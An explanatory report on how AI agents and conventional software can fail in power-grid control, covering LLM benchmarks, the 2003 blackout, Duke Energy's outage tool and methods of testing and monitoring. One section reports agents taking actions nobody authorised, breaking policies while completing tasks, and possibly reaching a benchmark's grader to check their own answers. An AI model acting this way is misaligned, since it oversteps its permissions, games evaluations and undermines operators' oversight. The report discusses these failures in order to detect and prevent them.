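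The agents could also adjust generation in advance to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models did. A script that made such adjustments reduced the average severity of the worst 20 cases by only 7.7%, so the available adjustments may not have helped much. The test also used DC power flow, a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could not have revealed the kind of voltage problem that caused the Iberian blackout.

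### Combining many records

Engineers spend much of their work combining facts from different records before they calculate anything. PowerBench tests this skill with 300 questions about 761 imaginary devices, whose records include almost 25,000 documents and over 13 million rows of hourly readings. The questions include what happened to a device after an inspection, whether an alarm should have gone off under the conditions in a fault report, and which of several devices deviated most from normal.

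In one example, the fault report describes a device under low load, so the question's rules raise its alarm limit from 85°C to 102°C. An agent that misread the load as high would use 68°C and might report a false alarm. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because using 102°C instead of 68°C could hide a real fault.

Wang and colleagues calculated the correct answers by running the rules on the readings. They gave each of nine models 50 tool calls and five minutes per question, and counted an answer as correct only if every part matched. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 74.2% across the three question types. It answered 85.0% of the inspection questions and 88.9% of the alarm questions correctly, but only 48.7% of the comparisons. Comparisons make up half of the benchmark, so its score on all 300 questions was lower, at 68%.

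Some models could handle one device but not several. Doubao-Seed-Evolving had the best score on the inspection questions, 86.7%, and did not get a single comparison right. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on comparisons fell from 60% with three devices to 46% with four and 40% with five. That is close to what one would expect if it had an independent 84% chance of handling each device correctly, since

0.84³ ≈ 0.59, 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50 and 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

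At the same rate, it would complete only about 3% of comparisons between 20 devices without an error. This estimate is rough because the groups contained different questions. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran out of time on 48% of the five-device questions, compared with 4% of the three-device questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that many failures happened after the models had found the evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results on the inspection questions support this, since it retrieved about 96% of the required evidence but answered only 50% of the questions correctly. Their argument is weaker for the comparisons. They cite Kimi K3, which used its tools reliably but answered only 2.7% correctly. However, it retrieved only 68% of the evidence on average, and a comparison can fail if the records for even one device are missing, so incomplete retrieval may explain many of its errors.

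### A checked plan and an assured plan

Connecting a language model to conventional engineering software prevents many calculation errors, but someone still has to decide what counts as a successful result. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) built an agent that turns plain-English requests into calls to power-flow software. They tested it with six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and reported a 100% success rate in finding the cheapest generator outputs for a standard 118-bus network.

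In one sample run, the agent reported that the calculation had converged (the software had settled on a solution) and that no voltage or line limit was broken. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, but the same report listed 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868.4 MW of generation, a gap of 373.6 MW, or about 9% of demand. The agent flagged the gap and suggested that the two totals might use different definitions, but a check for only convergence and broken limits would have passed the result.

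Jin and colleagues also asked the six models for the five most critical lines in the network. Five gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, but they suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found conditions the rest missed. If so, the other five understated the danger. The network has only 186 lines and transformers, so a conventional program could settle the question by calculating the effect of losing each one.

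Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, review agents for power grids and three other fields. They find that developers of grid agents often check whether a plan is feasible but do not prove that the agent can never take an unsafe step. The difference can be written as

checked: g(u, x₀) ≤ 0

assured: g(u, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X

Here u is the plan and g is the largest amount by which any limit is exceeded. A negative g means that every limit is met with some margin. The check uses only x₀, one estimate of the grid's condition, but the assurance covers X, all the conditions the operator has decided to allow for.

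Suppose a plan puts 950 MW on a line with a limit of 1,000 MW. It passes the simple check. But if demand could be 8% higher than forecast, and the line's flow rises in proportion, the line could carry 1,026 MW. To stay within the limit throughout that range, the plan must put no more than about 926 MW on the line, which is 24 MW less than originally planned.

A plan can also overload a line partway through, even if its final arrangement is safe. An agent might propose opening one switch and then closing another, which would leave a line at 900 MW, within its limit. If the line carries 1,150 MW between the two actions, a check of only the final arrangement would miss the overload. Any assurance that the plan is safe has to cover each intermediate state and the possibility that the second switch fails to close.

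This arguably asks more of AI than of existing tools. Conventional dispatch programs also work from an estimate of the grid's condition and a list of contingencies, and nobody proves that they are safe in every situation. But they apply the same constraints every time they run, so engineers know which limits they enforce. An AI agent may choose a different tool on the next run or skip a calculation, so it is reasonable to ask for assurance that every command passes through the same checks, even if nobody can guarantee safety in conditions outside X.

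The scope and accuracy of a model also limit any assurance based on it. Proof that a plan respects every line limit under DC power flow does not show that voltages will stay within limits, and a proof based on an outdated network model may not hold for the current network.

### From benchmark scores to a control room

These three benchmarks are most useful for rejecting unsuitable systems. An agent that tries to discharge an empty battery in a small exercise is not ready to advise on a large network. Trashchenkov calls his benchmark a "deployment filter" because it can identify which agents are worth testing with a full simulator, but passing it does not show that an agent is fit for operational use.

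The scores also measure different abilities. GPT-5.5 came close to the maximum on Trashchenkov's tasks but found only 30% of the most dangerous outages in PowerAgentBench-SS. An operator who saw only the first score might expect the model to screen contingencies well. Neither score is enough to estimate the probability of an outage, which also depends on how often the agent faces each kind of task, how serious its mistakes are and how many of them other safeguards catch.

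None of the three benchmarks covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both introduced in September 2026. One tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other two tested the older GPT-5.5. Newer models may do much better on these tasks, but operators would still need to repeat the tests with the exact model, tools and settings they intend to use, since Trashchenkov found that the program surrounding the model could alone change a score by 0.34.

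These tests also leave out conditions that occur in control rooms. Measurements may be missing or several minutes old, a tool may stop responding, and the network may change while the agent is working. Al-Refai and colleagues found that published tests of grid agents rarely cover cascades, corrupted measurements or outdated network layouts. They also describe GAIA, an assistant for dispatchers whose recommendations in rare events could be correct but late or not urgent enough. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would give such advice full credit, even if a line had already disconnected.

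### Changes made without permission

An agent can also keep the network within every physical limit and still do something nobody asked for. Suppose an engineer asks whether opening a line would relieve a transformer, and the agent opens the line. Flows may stay within their limits, and the network may still be able to survive the loss of another component. But a crew about to start work nearby was relying on the existing arrangement, and the agent had no information about this.

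This differs from a wrong calculation because a feasibility check would approve the action. The cause may be a misspecification, where the written instructions failed to distinguish between studying a change and making it. Alternatively, the model may have misread clear instructions, or someone may have given an advisory tool an account that could control switches. To find such failures, an operator has to compare each action with the agent's permissions as well as the network's limits.

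In 2026, leading AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, not specific to power grids, in which agents completed 24.3% of their tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. More than a third of the completed tasks therefore involved a violation. Counting only completed tasks would have hidden these violations, and could favour agents that skip approvals to finish more tasks.

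Trashchenkov faced a smaller version of the problem in his own tests. An agent that can browse a computer's files might find the grading program and check its own answers, and he points out that telling it not to would not stop it. He removed the answers and ran each task in a separate workspace, but acknowledges that an agent that kept searching the computer could still reach the grader. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend a similar separation for grid agents, with different access rights for advising, supervising and controlling equipment. An agent meant only to answer questions would then have no account that could open a switch.

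## Poor implementation

An AI tool can be poorly implemented even if its model is accurate and its objective is right. Giving an advisory agent an account that can open switches is one such fault, but most are more ordinary, such as giving the tool wrong data or forgetting to switch it back on. The best-documented cases come from conventional control-room software, but AI tools would depend on the same data feeds and staff.

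### Wrong units and signs

Suppose a forecasting model takes temperatures in Celsius, and one January the weather supplier switches its feed to Fahrenheit. The temperature one night is 14°F (−10°C), but the model treats it as 14°C. With the demand figures from the cold-weather example, it forecasts no more than 80,000 MW when demand will reach 115,000 MW. A check for impossible temperatures would catch the change in July, when the feed shows 95, but not in January, because 14 is an ordinary temperature in either unit. The operator would see demand rise further above the forecast each hour, with no error message. Stewart and colleagues recommend storing the source, time and unit with every reading to prevent such misunderstandings.

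Mismatched sign conventions cause similar trouble. One supplier may use a positive number for a battery that is discharging, and another for one that is charging. Suppose an area is 50 MW short of power, and a controller orders a battery to discharge 50 MW. If the two use opposite conventions, the battery charges at 50 MW instead, and the shortage grows to 100 MW. If the controller then adds that shortage to its previous order, the next order is 150 MW and the shortage becomes 200 MW. The shortage keeps doubling until the battery reaches its limit. The order and the battery's metered output move in opposite directions, which is easy for the operator to spot if both are on the same screen.

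### Readings from different moments

Control rooms combine data that arrive at very different rates. In an example from Stewart and colleagues, phasor measurement units send 30 readings a second, SCADA sends one every four seconds, and weather data arrive every five minutes. Software has to align these data before a model can use them together.

Suppose a line carries 600 MW, and a power station failure reduces the flow to 400 MW. If the latest reading from one end was taken just before the failure and the latest from the other end just after it, 200 MW appears to be lost along the line. A fault detector could report a short circuit. The alarm would clear at the next scan, and after a few such alarms the operator might start to ignore the detector.

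Phasor measurement units need much more exact timing because they compare the alternating wave at different places. Power tends to flow from places where the wave is ahead to places where it is behind. At 60 Hz, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured wave by

360 × 60 × 0.001 = 21.6 degrees

A model could mistake a shift that large for a sign of a heavily stressed grid. The operator would see one location differing from its neighbours by a constant amount, while the measured power flows looked normal.

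Data can also be correctly aligned but too old. Stewart and colleagues describe an AI system that should adjust a battery within one second, but its data takes five seconds to arrive. Suppose the grid's frequency swings every ten seconds, and the battery should reduce the swing by discharging when frequency is low. With a five-second delay, it discharges when frequency is high and makes the swing larger. The operator would see the swing grow when the battery is switched on and shrink when it is switched off. Every reading would be accurate, and only the time stamps would show the delay.

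### Old models and missing priorities

An outdated network model usually causes detectable errors in a state estimator. For example, a line may be out of service, with its meter reading zero, while the model still lists it as in service with an expected flow of 400 MW. If the meter's usual error is 10 MW, this reading could add (400 / 10)² = 1,600 to the estimator's error score, where a normal reading adds about 1. The estimator may spread the discrepancy over nearby readings or fail to find an acceptable solution, so the operator would see a large mismatch or no result. A learned model without such a score might show nothing unusual.

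A supplier can also deliver a tool that runs perfectly but does not reflect the utility's priorities. Several companies may contribute to the tool, including the main supplier, the firm that installs it and the developer of the underlying model. Stewart and colleagues warn that if any of them does not understand the utility's main objectives, the tool may not meet all of the utility's safety and reliability needs.

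A tool for restoring power after a storm might rank circuits by number of customers. It would reconnect a circuit with 3,000 homes before one with a hospital and 400 homes. The operator would see a list of feasible, efficient steps with the hospital near the bottom. This is an implementation fault if the product has a field for critical customers and the installers left it blank. If the supplier never provided for critical customers, it is a misspecification, which careful installation cannot correct.

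Some faults go unnoticed until someone needs the tool. An untested update may work in routine use and then fail on a larger task. A tool left switched off may still display its last result, so the operator sees an unchanging screen with no sign of trouble.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

A tool left switched off contributed to the largest blackout in North American history. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates the US cost at between $4 billion and $10 billion. Conventional software failed that afternoon at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional operator that monitored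 FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

MISO's problems began at about 12:15 pm, when its state estimator produced a result that did not fit the measurements. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had linked its status to the estimator. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good result by 1:00 pm. When he went to lunch, he forgot to turn the trigger back on.

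His colleagues noticed at about 2:40 pm. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had disconnected. Its status was not linked to the estimator either, so the program failed again. MISO did not return the estimator and its contingency analysis to normal operation until 4:04 pm.

At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled at 2:14 pm while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and the operators received no more alarms. At 2:41 pm the server running the software failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working.

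The operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). If they had known earlier, they could have warned MISO and neighbouring utilities to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely, although no specific procedure required them to give such a warning.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three 345 kV lines, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41 pm. All three touched overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency limits, and the first was at about 44% of its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the lower-voltage 138 kV network began to fail. Just before 4:06 pm, protection disconnected another 345 kV line, from Sammis to Star, because its high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit, although there was none. The cascade then spread too quickly for anyone to stop it.

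| What went wrong | Class | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled, and the backup took over the stalled program | Malfunction | Operators received no alarms as their lines disconnected |
| FirstEnergy's computer staff did not check the alarms after the restart | Implementation fault | The alarm failure went on longer |
| Nobody had linked two lines' status to MISO's estimator | Implementation fault | The estimator could not produce a usable result |
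| An analyst left the estimator's trigger off | Implementation fault | MISO lost about 100 minutes before it found the second problem |
| Protection on the Sammis–Star line treated a heavy load as a short circuit | Misspecification | The uncontrollable cascade began |
| FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines | None of the four | Three major lines disconnected |

The table lists no learned-model errors because none of this software was trained on data. The alarm failure may have come from a coding mistake, but a frozen process still counts as a malfunction because the program stopped working.

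The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional operators. The software failures contributed to the inadequate awareness and diagnostic support, but they did not disconnect any lines. If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, customers might have kept their power that afternoon even though the alarms failed.

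The software failures used up the time available to respond. The investigators' simulations showed that the grid could still withstand the loss of any one element until the first of the three lines disconnected at 3:05 pm. On its normal five-minute cycle, MISO's contingency analysis could have revealed the new danger by about 3:10 pm, some 55 minutes before the Sammis–Star line disconnected. The investigators estimated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected would have prevented the blackout. This is about 2.4% of the demand in the area that eventually lost power.

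Working software would not have guaranteed that decision. Neighbouring utilities and others had telephoned FirstEnergy's control room about the trouble, but its operators still did not grasp how serious it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes the investigators' finding that the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system". An AI assistant that summarised the alarms would not have helped either, because the alarms had stopped.

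### Duke Energy's tool for rotating outages

On 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, two Duke Energy companies in the Carolinas ran short of power and had to shed load. They used an automatic tool designed to disconnect a group of local circuits, restore them after 15 to 30 minutes and then disconnect another group. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Inspection and Examination Report of Duke Energy Carolinas, LLC* (2023) confirms that the tool failed at both companies. The report treats the tool as ordinary software, not AI.

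At Duke Energy Progress, the tool disconnected 600 MW at 6:50 am and stopped responding seven minutes later, when it tried to restore customers. At Duke Energy Carolinas, it carried out three orders totalling 1,000 MW but failed at 7:54 am when staff requested another 300 MW. Both companies turned it off and restored customers by hand.

About 94,900 customers in South Carolina lost power for an average of just under three hours, and some lost it for more than ten. Because of the tool's problems, Duke also wrongly told customers to expect their power back within 30 to 60 minutes.

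The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff links the failure to a software update that caused problems between the tool and other Duke programs. Duke had tested the tool only in a simulation and with smaller loads, because a live test would have meant cutting off customers. INDY Week reported that the company had used the tool since 2017 and tested it on 12 December, twelve days before it failed. Duke's managers could therefore rely on a recent successful test, but that test had not covered the task the tool would face.

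The tool froze because two programs were incompatible, which is an implementation fault rather than a malfunction. The distinction affects the repair, because a restart can clear a chance crash but not an incompatibility. Duke installed a corrected version and again tested it in a simulation. The state's report recommends charting which programs depend on one another, so that staff know what to retest after each update.

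The tool made the outages longer but did not cause the shortage. At the estimated peak, 5,326 MW of Duke's generation was unavailable. The demand forecast was also too low. On the morning of 23 December, Duke expected a peak of 33,273 MW the next day, while the state's report estimates that demand would have reached 36,543 MW without load shedding and other reductions. The 3,270 MW difference exceeded the 2,600 MW of reserves Duke expected to have.

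Duke's forecasting models used past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar, and had no record of similar cold so early in the winter. On 22 December, Duke's meteorologists raised concerns that the models would underestimate the effect of the wind and cold. This part of the error resembles distribution shift, which causes errors in machine-learning models, though the state's report does not say whether Duke's models used machine learning. Duke also failed to update its forecast of the next day's peak as conditions changed on 23 December. Training the models better would not have corrected this second error, which was in how people used them, so it counts as an implementation fault.

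### Has AI caused an outage?

Official investigators did not blame AI for the 2003 blackout, the solar inverter losses of 2016 and 2017, Duke's failed tool or the Iberian blackout of 2025. These are only a few well-documented events, so they cannot show that AI has never interrupted supply.

Public records could easily miss a case. An investigator may write "software failure" without establishing whether the software included a trained model, or may blame a bad AI forecast on unexpected weather. A near miss leaves even less evidence, since an operator who rejects a dangerous recommendation may have no outage to report.

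Companies also withhold some of the evidence. Duke claimed legal privilege over its draft analysis of what caused the December outages, so the state's investigators could not use it. Companies involved in an AI failure have a further reason to stay silent, because each could lose by being the first to call AI the cause. Stewart and colleagues point out that when an AI device causes a grid event, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI supplier, the utility or the operator is liable.

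Successes are easier to find than failures. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to predict which transformers are close to failure and to reroute power. A trade publication cited by Stewart and colleagues reports that the system has prevented 536 outages. Judging its overall effect on reliability would also require knowing how many outages it caused or prolonged. New York has ordered its utilities to list their uses of AI. The lists will not count these outages, but they should help investigators find out whether AI was involved when something goes wrong.

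### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), an analyst firm that sells advice to businesses, predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release gives no probability, no data and no past case. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggests that the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". The forecast depends on four premises, some of which the release leaves unstated:

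1. People will make mistakes when they configure or update AI systems.
2. Small changes to a complex model can have effects that even its developers cannot predict.
3. AI has enough control over essential equipment to shut it down.
4. A wrong action can get past the safeguards and spread across a region or country before people can stop it.

Evidence from conventional software strongly supports the first premise. MISO's analyst forgot to turn a trigger back on, and an update disabled Duke's tool when the company needed it most. Nothing suggests that people will be more careful with AI.

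There is some evidence for the second. Trashchenkov's scores show how much the software around a model matters, but they don't show that people would fail to notice the difference before use. And a misplaced decimal can do damage without an opaque model, as the battery with the wrong price feed showed.

The third premise is the weakest. Gartner states that modern power networks rely on AI to balance generation and consumption in real time, but ERCOT, for example, still uses conventional software for this. Gartner's example is a predictive model that mistakes demand for instability and triggers load shedding across whole regions or countries. Such a model would need to be authorized to disconnect customers. In the outages described here, people ordered the disconnections or fixed-rule equipment carried them out automatically. AI operates with fewer restrictions at the edges of the grid, but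 a single mistake there affects less equipment unless many devices make the same one.

The physical part of the fourth premise is well supported, since the Iberian blackout spread across two countries in less than a minute. But several safeguards were already weak that day, so the blackout does not show that one wrong AI output could cause a similar one.

The forecast covers many countries, so it could come true even if the risk in each one is small. The G20 has 19 member countries, besides the European Union and the African Union. If each country had an independent 1% chance of such a shutdown every year, the chance of at least one in two years would be

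1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%

A shutdown would be more likely than not only if the annual chance in each country were at least about 1.8%, or one shutdown per country every 55 years. Gartner provides no basis for estimating that rate.

Its wording is also ambiguous. Shutting down "national critical infrastructure" could mean a national blackout or the loss of one important power station for an afternoon. The second is much more plausible by 2028, because it requires only one badly configured system with control over one site. Even then, investigators would have to show that the AI was misconfigured and that the same mistake in ordinary software would not have shut down the station.

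## Detecting a fault before and during use

An operator can look for faults by reviewing the specification, replaying past events, simulating rare ones, running the system without authority to act, and monitoring it after release. The table shows what each method can find.

| Method | Misspecification | Learned-model error | Implementation fault | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification review | Yes, if staff think of the missing limit | No | No | No |
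| Replay of past events | Only if testers score the operator's goals | Yes, in conditions like those recorded | Some, if the replay uses the real data connections | Rarely |
| Simulation of rare contingencies | Only if testers score the operator's goals | Yes, where the simulator is accurate | Some, if the test includes the installed software | Only if testers cause one |
| Running beside the operator | Some, through disagreements with staff | Frequent errors | Yes for incoming data, no for outgoing commands | Those that occur during the trial |
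| Monitoring after release | Only with separate measures of the operator's goals | Yes, where the outcome becomes known | Many | Most |

### Reviewing the specification with control-room staff

A specification review can take place before anyone trains a model. Someone who understands the objective function explains to control-room staff what the system would do if it followed the specification exactly. Stewart and colleagues note that some suppliers know AI and others know utilities, but building a successful tool requires both kinds of knowledge.

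One practical method is to describe two outcomes to staff, ask which they prefer, and compare their answer with the objective's ranking. In the earlier line example, staff would choose between paying $1,600 an hour to clear a 20 MW overload and leaving the line overloaded. If they would pay but the objective's penalty for the overload is only $1,200, the penalty is too low. However, ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations and more than half a million pairs to compare. Staff can judge only a small selection of these, which will leave out any situation that nobody thinks of.

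The review should also list the conditions the system has to work in, such as the range of temperatures and the number of lines out of service. Without such a list, nobody can tell when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which uses the term "operational design domain" for these conditions. The standard deals with hazards that can arise even when no part has broken, such as those from gaps in a specification.

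### Replaying past events

In a replay, testers feed the system the records of a past event in the order they arrived, then compare its output with what happened. A replay of Winter Storm Elliott, for example, could show whether a new forecasting model also underestimates demand in sudden cold. If the records pass through the same connections as live data, the replay can also reveal wrong units and signs.

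Replays can make a system look better than it is. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) replayed day-ahead demand forecasts for PJM and for ISO New England, the grid operator in the six north-eastern states. Each forecast used only the demand known by 10 am the day before, but it used the temperatures that later occurred. This is a fair way to compare forecasting methods, but a real forecaster would have to rely on a weather forecast and should expect an average error above the 2.13% reported for PJM.

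Test data can also be too similar to training data. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tests a model that detects electrical faults from 20-millisecond windows of measurements. Each window starts 2.5 milliseconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. Splitting the windows at random would have put near-copies of the training data in the test data. The researchers instead used all the windows from an episode either for training or for testing.

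The detector missed 0.007% of fully developed faults but 2.11% at their onset. Its false-trip rate, the share of healthy cases in which it would have disconnected equipment, was 0.079% overall and 0.138% after a fault had cleared, when the network may already have lost a line. The detector makes 400 decisions a second, so if the study counts each window separately, as its set-up suggests, a rate of 0.079% in continuous use would mean a false trip about every three seconds. Quiet hours are presumably much easier to classify than the test episodes, but the operator still needs to know the number of false trips per year, which the percentage doesn't provide.

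A recorded grid also can't respond to the AI system. If a battery scheduler sells 100 MWh during a replay, the recorded price stays the same, although a real sale might have lowered it. A replay will expose a misspecified objective only if testers look at results such as lost supply, because the system may do very well on the objective itself.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes n independent decisions, each with probability p of a dangerous failure. The chance that it makes all of them without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5%:

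(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call the result the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

An operator might tolerate one dangerous failure in ten years. For a system that makes hourly decisions, this is one failure in 87,600. Supporting a rate below that takes

n = 3 × 87,600 = 262,800 failure-free hours

or 30 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 415,600 hours, or 47 years. A clean three-month trial of 2,190 hours supports only a rate below 0.14% per hour, which would still allow 12 failures a year.

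The test takes just as long however often the system makes decisions. With a decision every five minutes, one failure in ten years is one in 1,051,200 decisions, and three times that many decisions still take 30 years. Testing at 100 sites at once would take under four months if the sites failed independently. But one heatwave could affect them all, and sites that use the same penalty share any error in it. The hours of a single cold spell aren't independent either, so 48 of them are closer to one trial than to 48. Suppliers also update their software, and each significant change weakens the evidence from earlier versions.

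### Simulating rare contingencies

Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on the conditions in which a failure is most likely. The overall failure rate is

p = h × a + (1 − h) × b

where h is the share of hours that are hard, a the probability of failure in a hard hour and b the probability in an ordinary one. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is hard, or about nine hours a year, and the system never fails in the others. To meet the target of one failure in 87,600 hours, it may fail in at most 1.14% of hard hours. By the same 3/n rule, 263 independent simulated cases without a failure are enough to support that rate.

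This reduction from 262,800 hours to 263 cases holds only if the testers have found the right hard cases and b is close to zero. If the system also fails in one ordinary hour out of 50,000, it misses the target however well it does in the simulation. If the estimate of h is too low and hard hours are ten times as common, the test needs 2,628 cases. The simulated cases must also resemble the hard hours that will occur, and the simulator must reproduce how the grid behaves in them.

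*Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (2026) gives one way to choose hard test cases. It tests power-flow software under four conditions: an intact network, the loss of one element, the loss of two, and strain so great that the equations barely have a solution. An operator could add combinations of conditions from its own history, such as a heatwave during maintenance.

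Testers should try a model on a network that was not in its training data. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) trained models on networks with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on one with 500. Training on several networks did not close the gap in accuracy, and randomly removing lines and generators during training made performance worse. A supplier's assurance that it trained a model on varied networks therefore does not replace a test. The study also reports the largest error at any bus, because an average could hide a serious error at one location.

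Both studies test only power-flow calculations and don't measure how errors would affect contingency screening or dispatch. To measure those effects, an operator has to simulate the whole chain, from the model's input to the equipment's response. The simulation can also expose a wrong objective if it tracks how many customers are disconnected. It will reveal malfunctions only if testers freeze a process or delay a data feed, and it can't reveal that the network model is outdated if the simulator uses the same model. Duke's tool for rotating outages worked in simulation but failed in use. According to Stewart and colleagues, larger utilities can try out AI tools on their own testbeds, while smaller ones have little freedom to experiment and may therefore have to rely on the vendor's tests.

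### Running beside the operator

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the system receives live data and records its recommendations while staff run the grid as before. Several weeks of this will usually expose delayed data, mismatched units and programs that crash every few days. Staff should make their own decisions before they see the system's output, so that the log records what they would have done without it.

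Disagreements between staff and the system are the most useful part of the log. If the system makes 2,190 hourly recommendations in three months and staff agree with 98% of them, they disagree with about 44, few enough to examine every one. Some will be errors by the learned model, and in others the system may have been right. A few may reveal a limit that nobody wrote down. Agreement is weaker evidence, because staff and the system may have relied on the same wrong forecast.

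Shadow mode cannot test what happens when the system's commands reach equipment, because the commands are never sent there. It would miss, for example, a battery that charges when it should discharge because two suppliers use opposite sign conventions. The trial also can't show whether staff will check the system's advice less carefully once they depend on it, and its three months may not include a severe storm.

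### Monitoring inputs after release

Once the system is in use, software can check that each reading is recent, falls within a plausible range and agrees with other sources. In the earlier example of a weather feed that switches to Fahrenheit, a temperature of −10°C arrives as 14, which looks normal for January but is 24 degrees away from the reading at a neighbouring station. Comparing each reading with the previous hour's would also catch the error, but only when the feed switches.

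Tight limits on many inputs produce false alarms. Suppose a model has 60 inputs, each of which stays within its limits 99.5% of the time. If they varied independently, at least one would be outside its limits in

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

of ordinary cases. Real inputs tend to move together, which lowers this figure.

Other monitors detect combinations of conditions unlike those in the training data. A temperature of −5°C may be normal in January and demand of 70,000 MW normal in May, but the two together would be unusual. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses differences between models' predictions to detect unfamiliar conditions on a simulated local network. Several models predict the range of results that an action might bring. If they all predict the same wide range, the result is uncertain because it depends on things like prices or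 sunshine, which are themselves uncertain. If their predictions differ, the training data probably contained few similar cases, and the learned controller should not decide. The models can still all make the same wrong prediction, since they learned from similar data.

Even a good detector of rare conditions will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten hours a year are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other hours. It would raise about 9 or 10 correct alarms and 437 false ones each year. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares such detectors on tasks outside the power industry, uses the false-alarm rate at 95% detection as one of its measures. It advises users to decide first whether they care most about ranking cases correctly, limiting false alarms or raising the alarm quickly, because the best detector depends on that choice.

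Input monitors also miss some dangerous changes. After a line goes out of service, every input can look normal while a model trained on the old network gives wrong answers. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) calls this an operator shift, using "operator" in the mathematical sense of a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

### Comparing outputs with physics

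A physics-based calculation can catch some of these wrong answers. *A Hybrid GNN-IZR Framework for Fast and Empirically Robust AC Power Flow* (Shamseldein, 2025) describes a neural network trained to predict voltages on a simulated 33-bus grid. A program calculates the power that those voltages imply at each bus and compares it with the power that should enter or leave there. If the mismatch is too large at any bus, or an input is unusually high, a conventional calculation replaces the prediction. On 7,500 deliberately stressed cases, the neural network alone failed 13.11% of the time, while the combined system never failed.

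The perfect score was guaranteed, because Shamseldein counted a prediction as a failure if its mismatch exceeded a threshold, and the check used the same threshold. In the same study, a standard version of Newton-Raphson, the usual way to calculate power flows, failed on every stressed case. An operator therefore has to test the comparison calculation under stress as well.

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, checked a chain of three AI agents on a simulated rural network. One agent forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a third sends commands to batteries and renewable generators. One of the checks calculates

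r = P₀ − (demand − local generation + losses)

where P₀ is the metered power entering the network and the other values come from the forecasts. If the meter shows 20 MW but the forecasts imply 17.5 MW, the 2.5 MW difference suggests an error. A trained model combines this with many other comparisons and decides which values to flag.

In the worst case, a wrong unit or scale in the third agent's message raised the voltage to 1.067 times its normal value, above the limit of 1.05. No measurement was faulty and no agent reported an error. With the checks and an automatic correction, the voltage at the same step was 1.043. Over the test days, 0.07% of voltages were outside their limits without protection, and none were with it. Without inserted errors, the false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of the chosen level. But simpler detectors kept voltages within limits almost as well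 when they used the same correction, so this experiment does not show that an operator needs such a complex checker.

The checks missed most outdated messages whose values were consistent with one another, and most forecast errors at a single bus. Outdated values can pass because they obeyed the laws of physics when they were current, and a small error at one bus can be hidden by the ordinary errors in the total. Time stamps would help detect outdated messages, unless an agent put a new time on old values. Only three of the 257 errors that Bahi and Masrur inserted into the forecasting and estimating agents led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the agent that sent the commands, which suggests that an operator with limited resources should check the final command first.

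### Drift in forecast error and operator overrides

Demand forecasts are easier to monitor because the operator soon learns the actual demand. But if today's forecast is too low, tomorrow's probably will be too, so five low forecasts in a row are weaker evidence of a lasting change than they seem. Nikseresht built a detector that allows for this persistence. The table gives its calculated delay in detecting a shift when it is set to average at least five years between false alarms. The size of the shift is given in standard deviations of the part of the daily error that past errors cannot predict.

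| Size of shift | No long-term persistence | Moderate persistence | Strong persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 16 days | 67 days | 350 days |
| Two standard deviations | 4 days | 8 days | 14 days |

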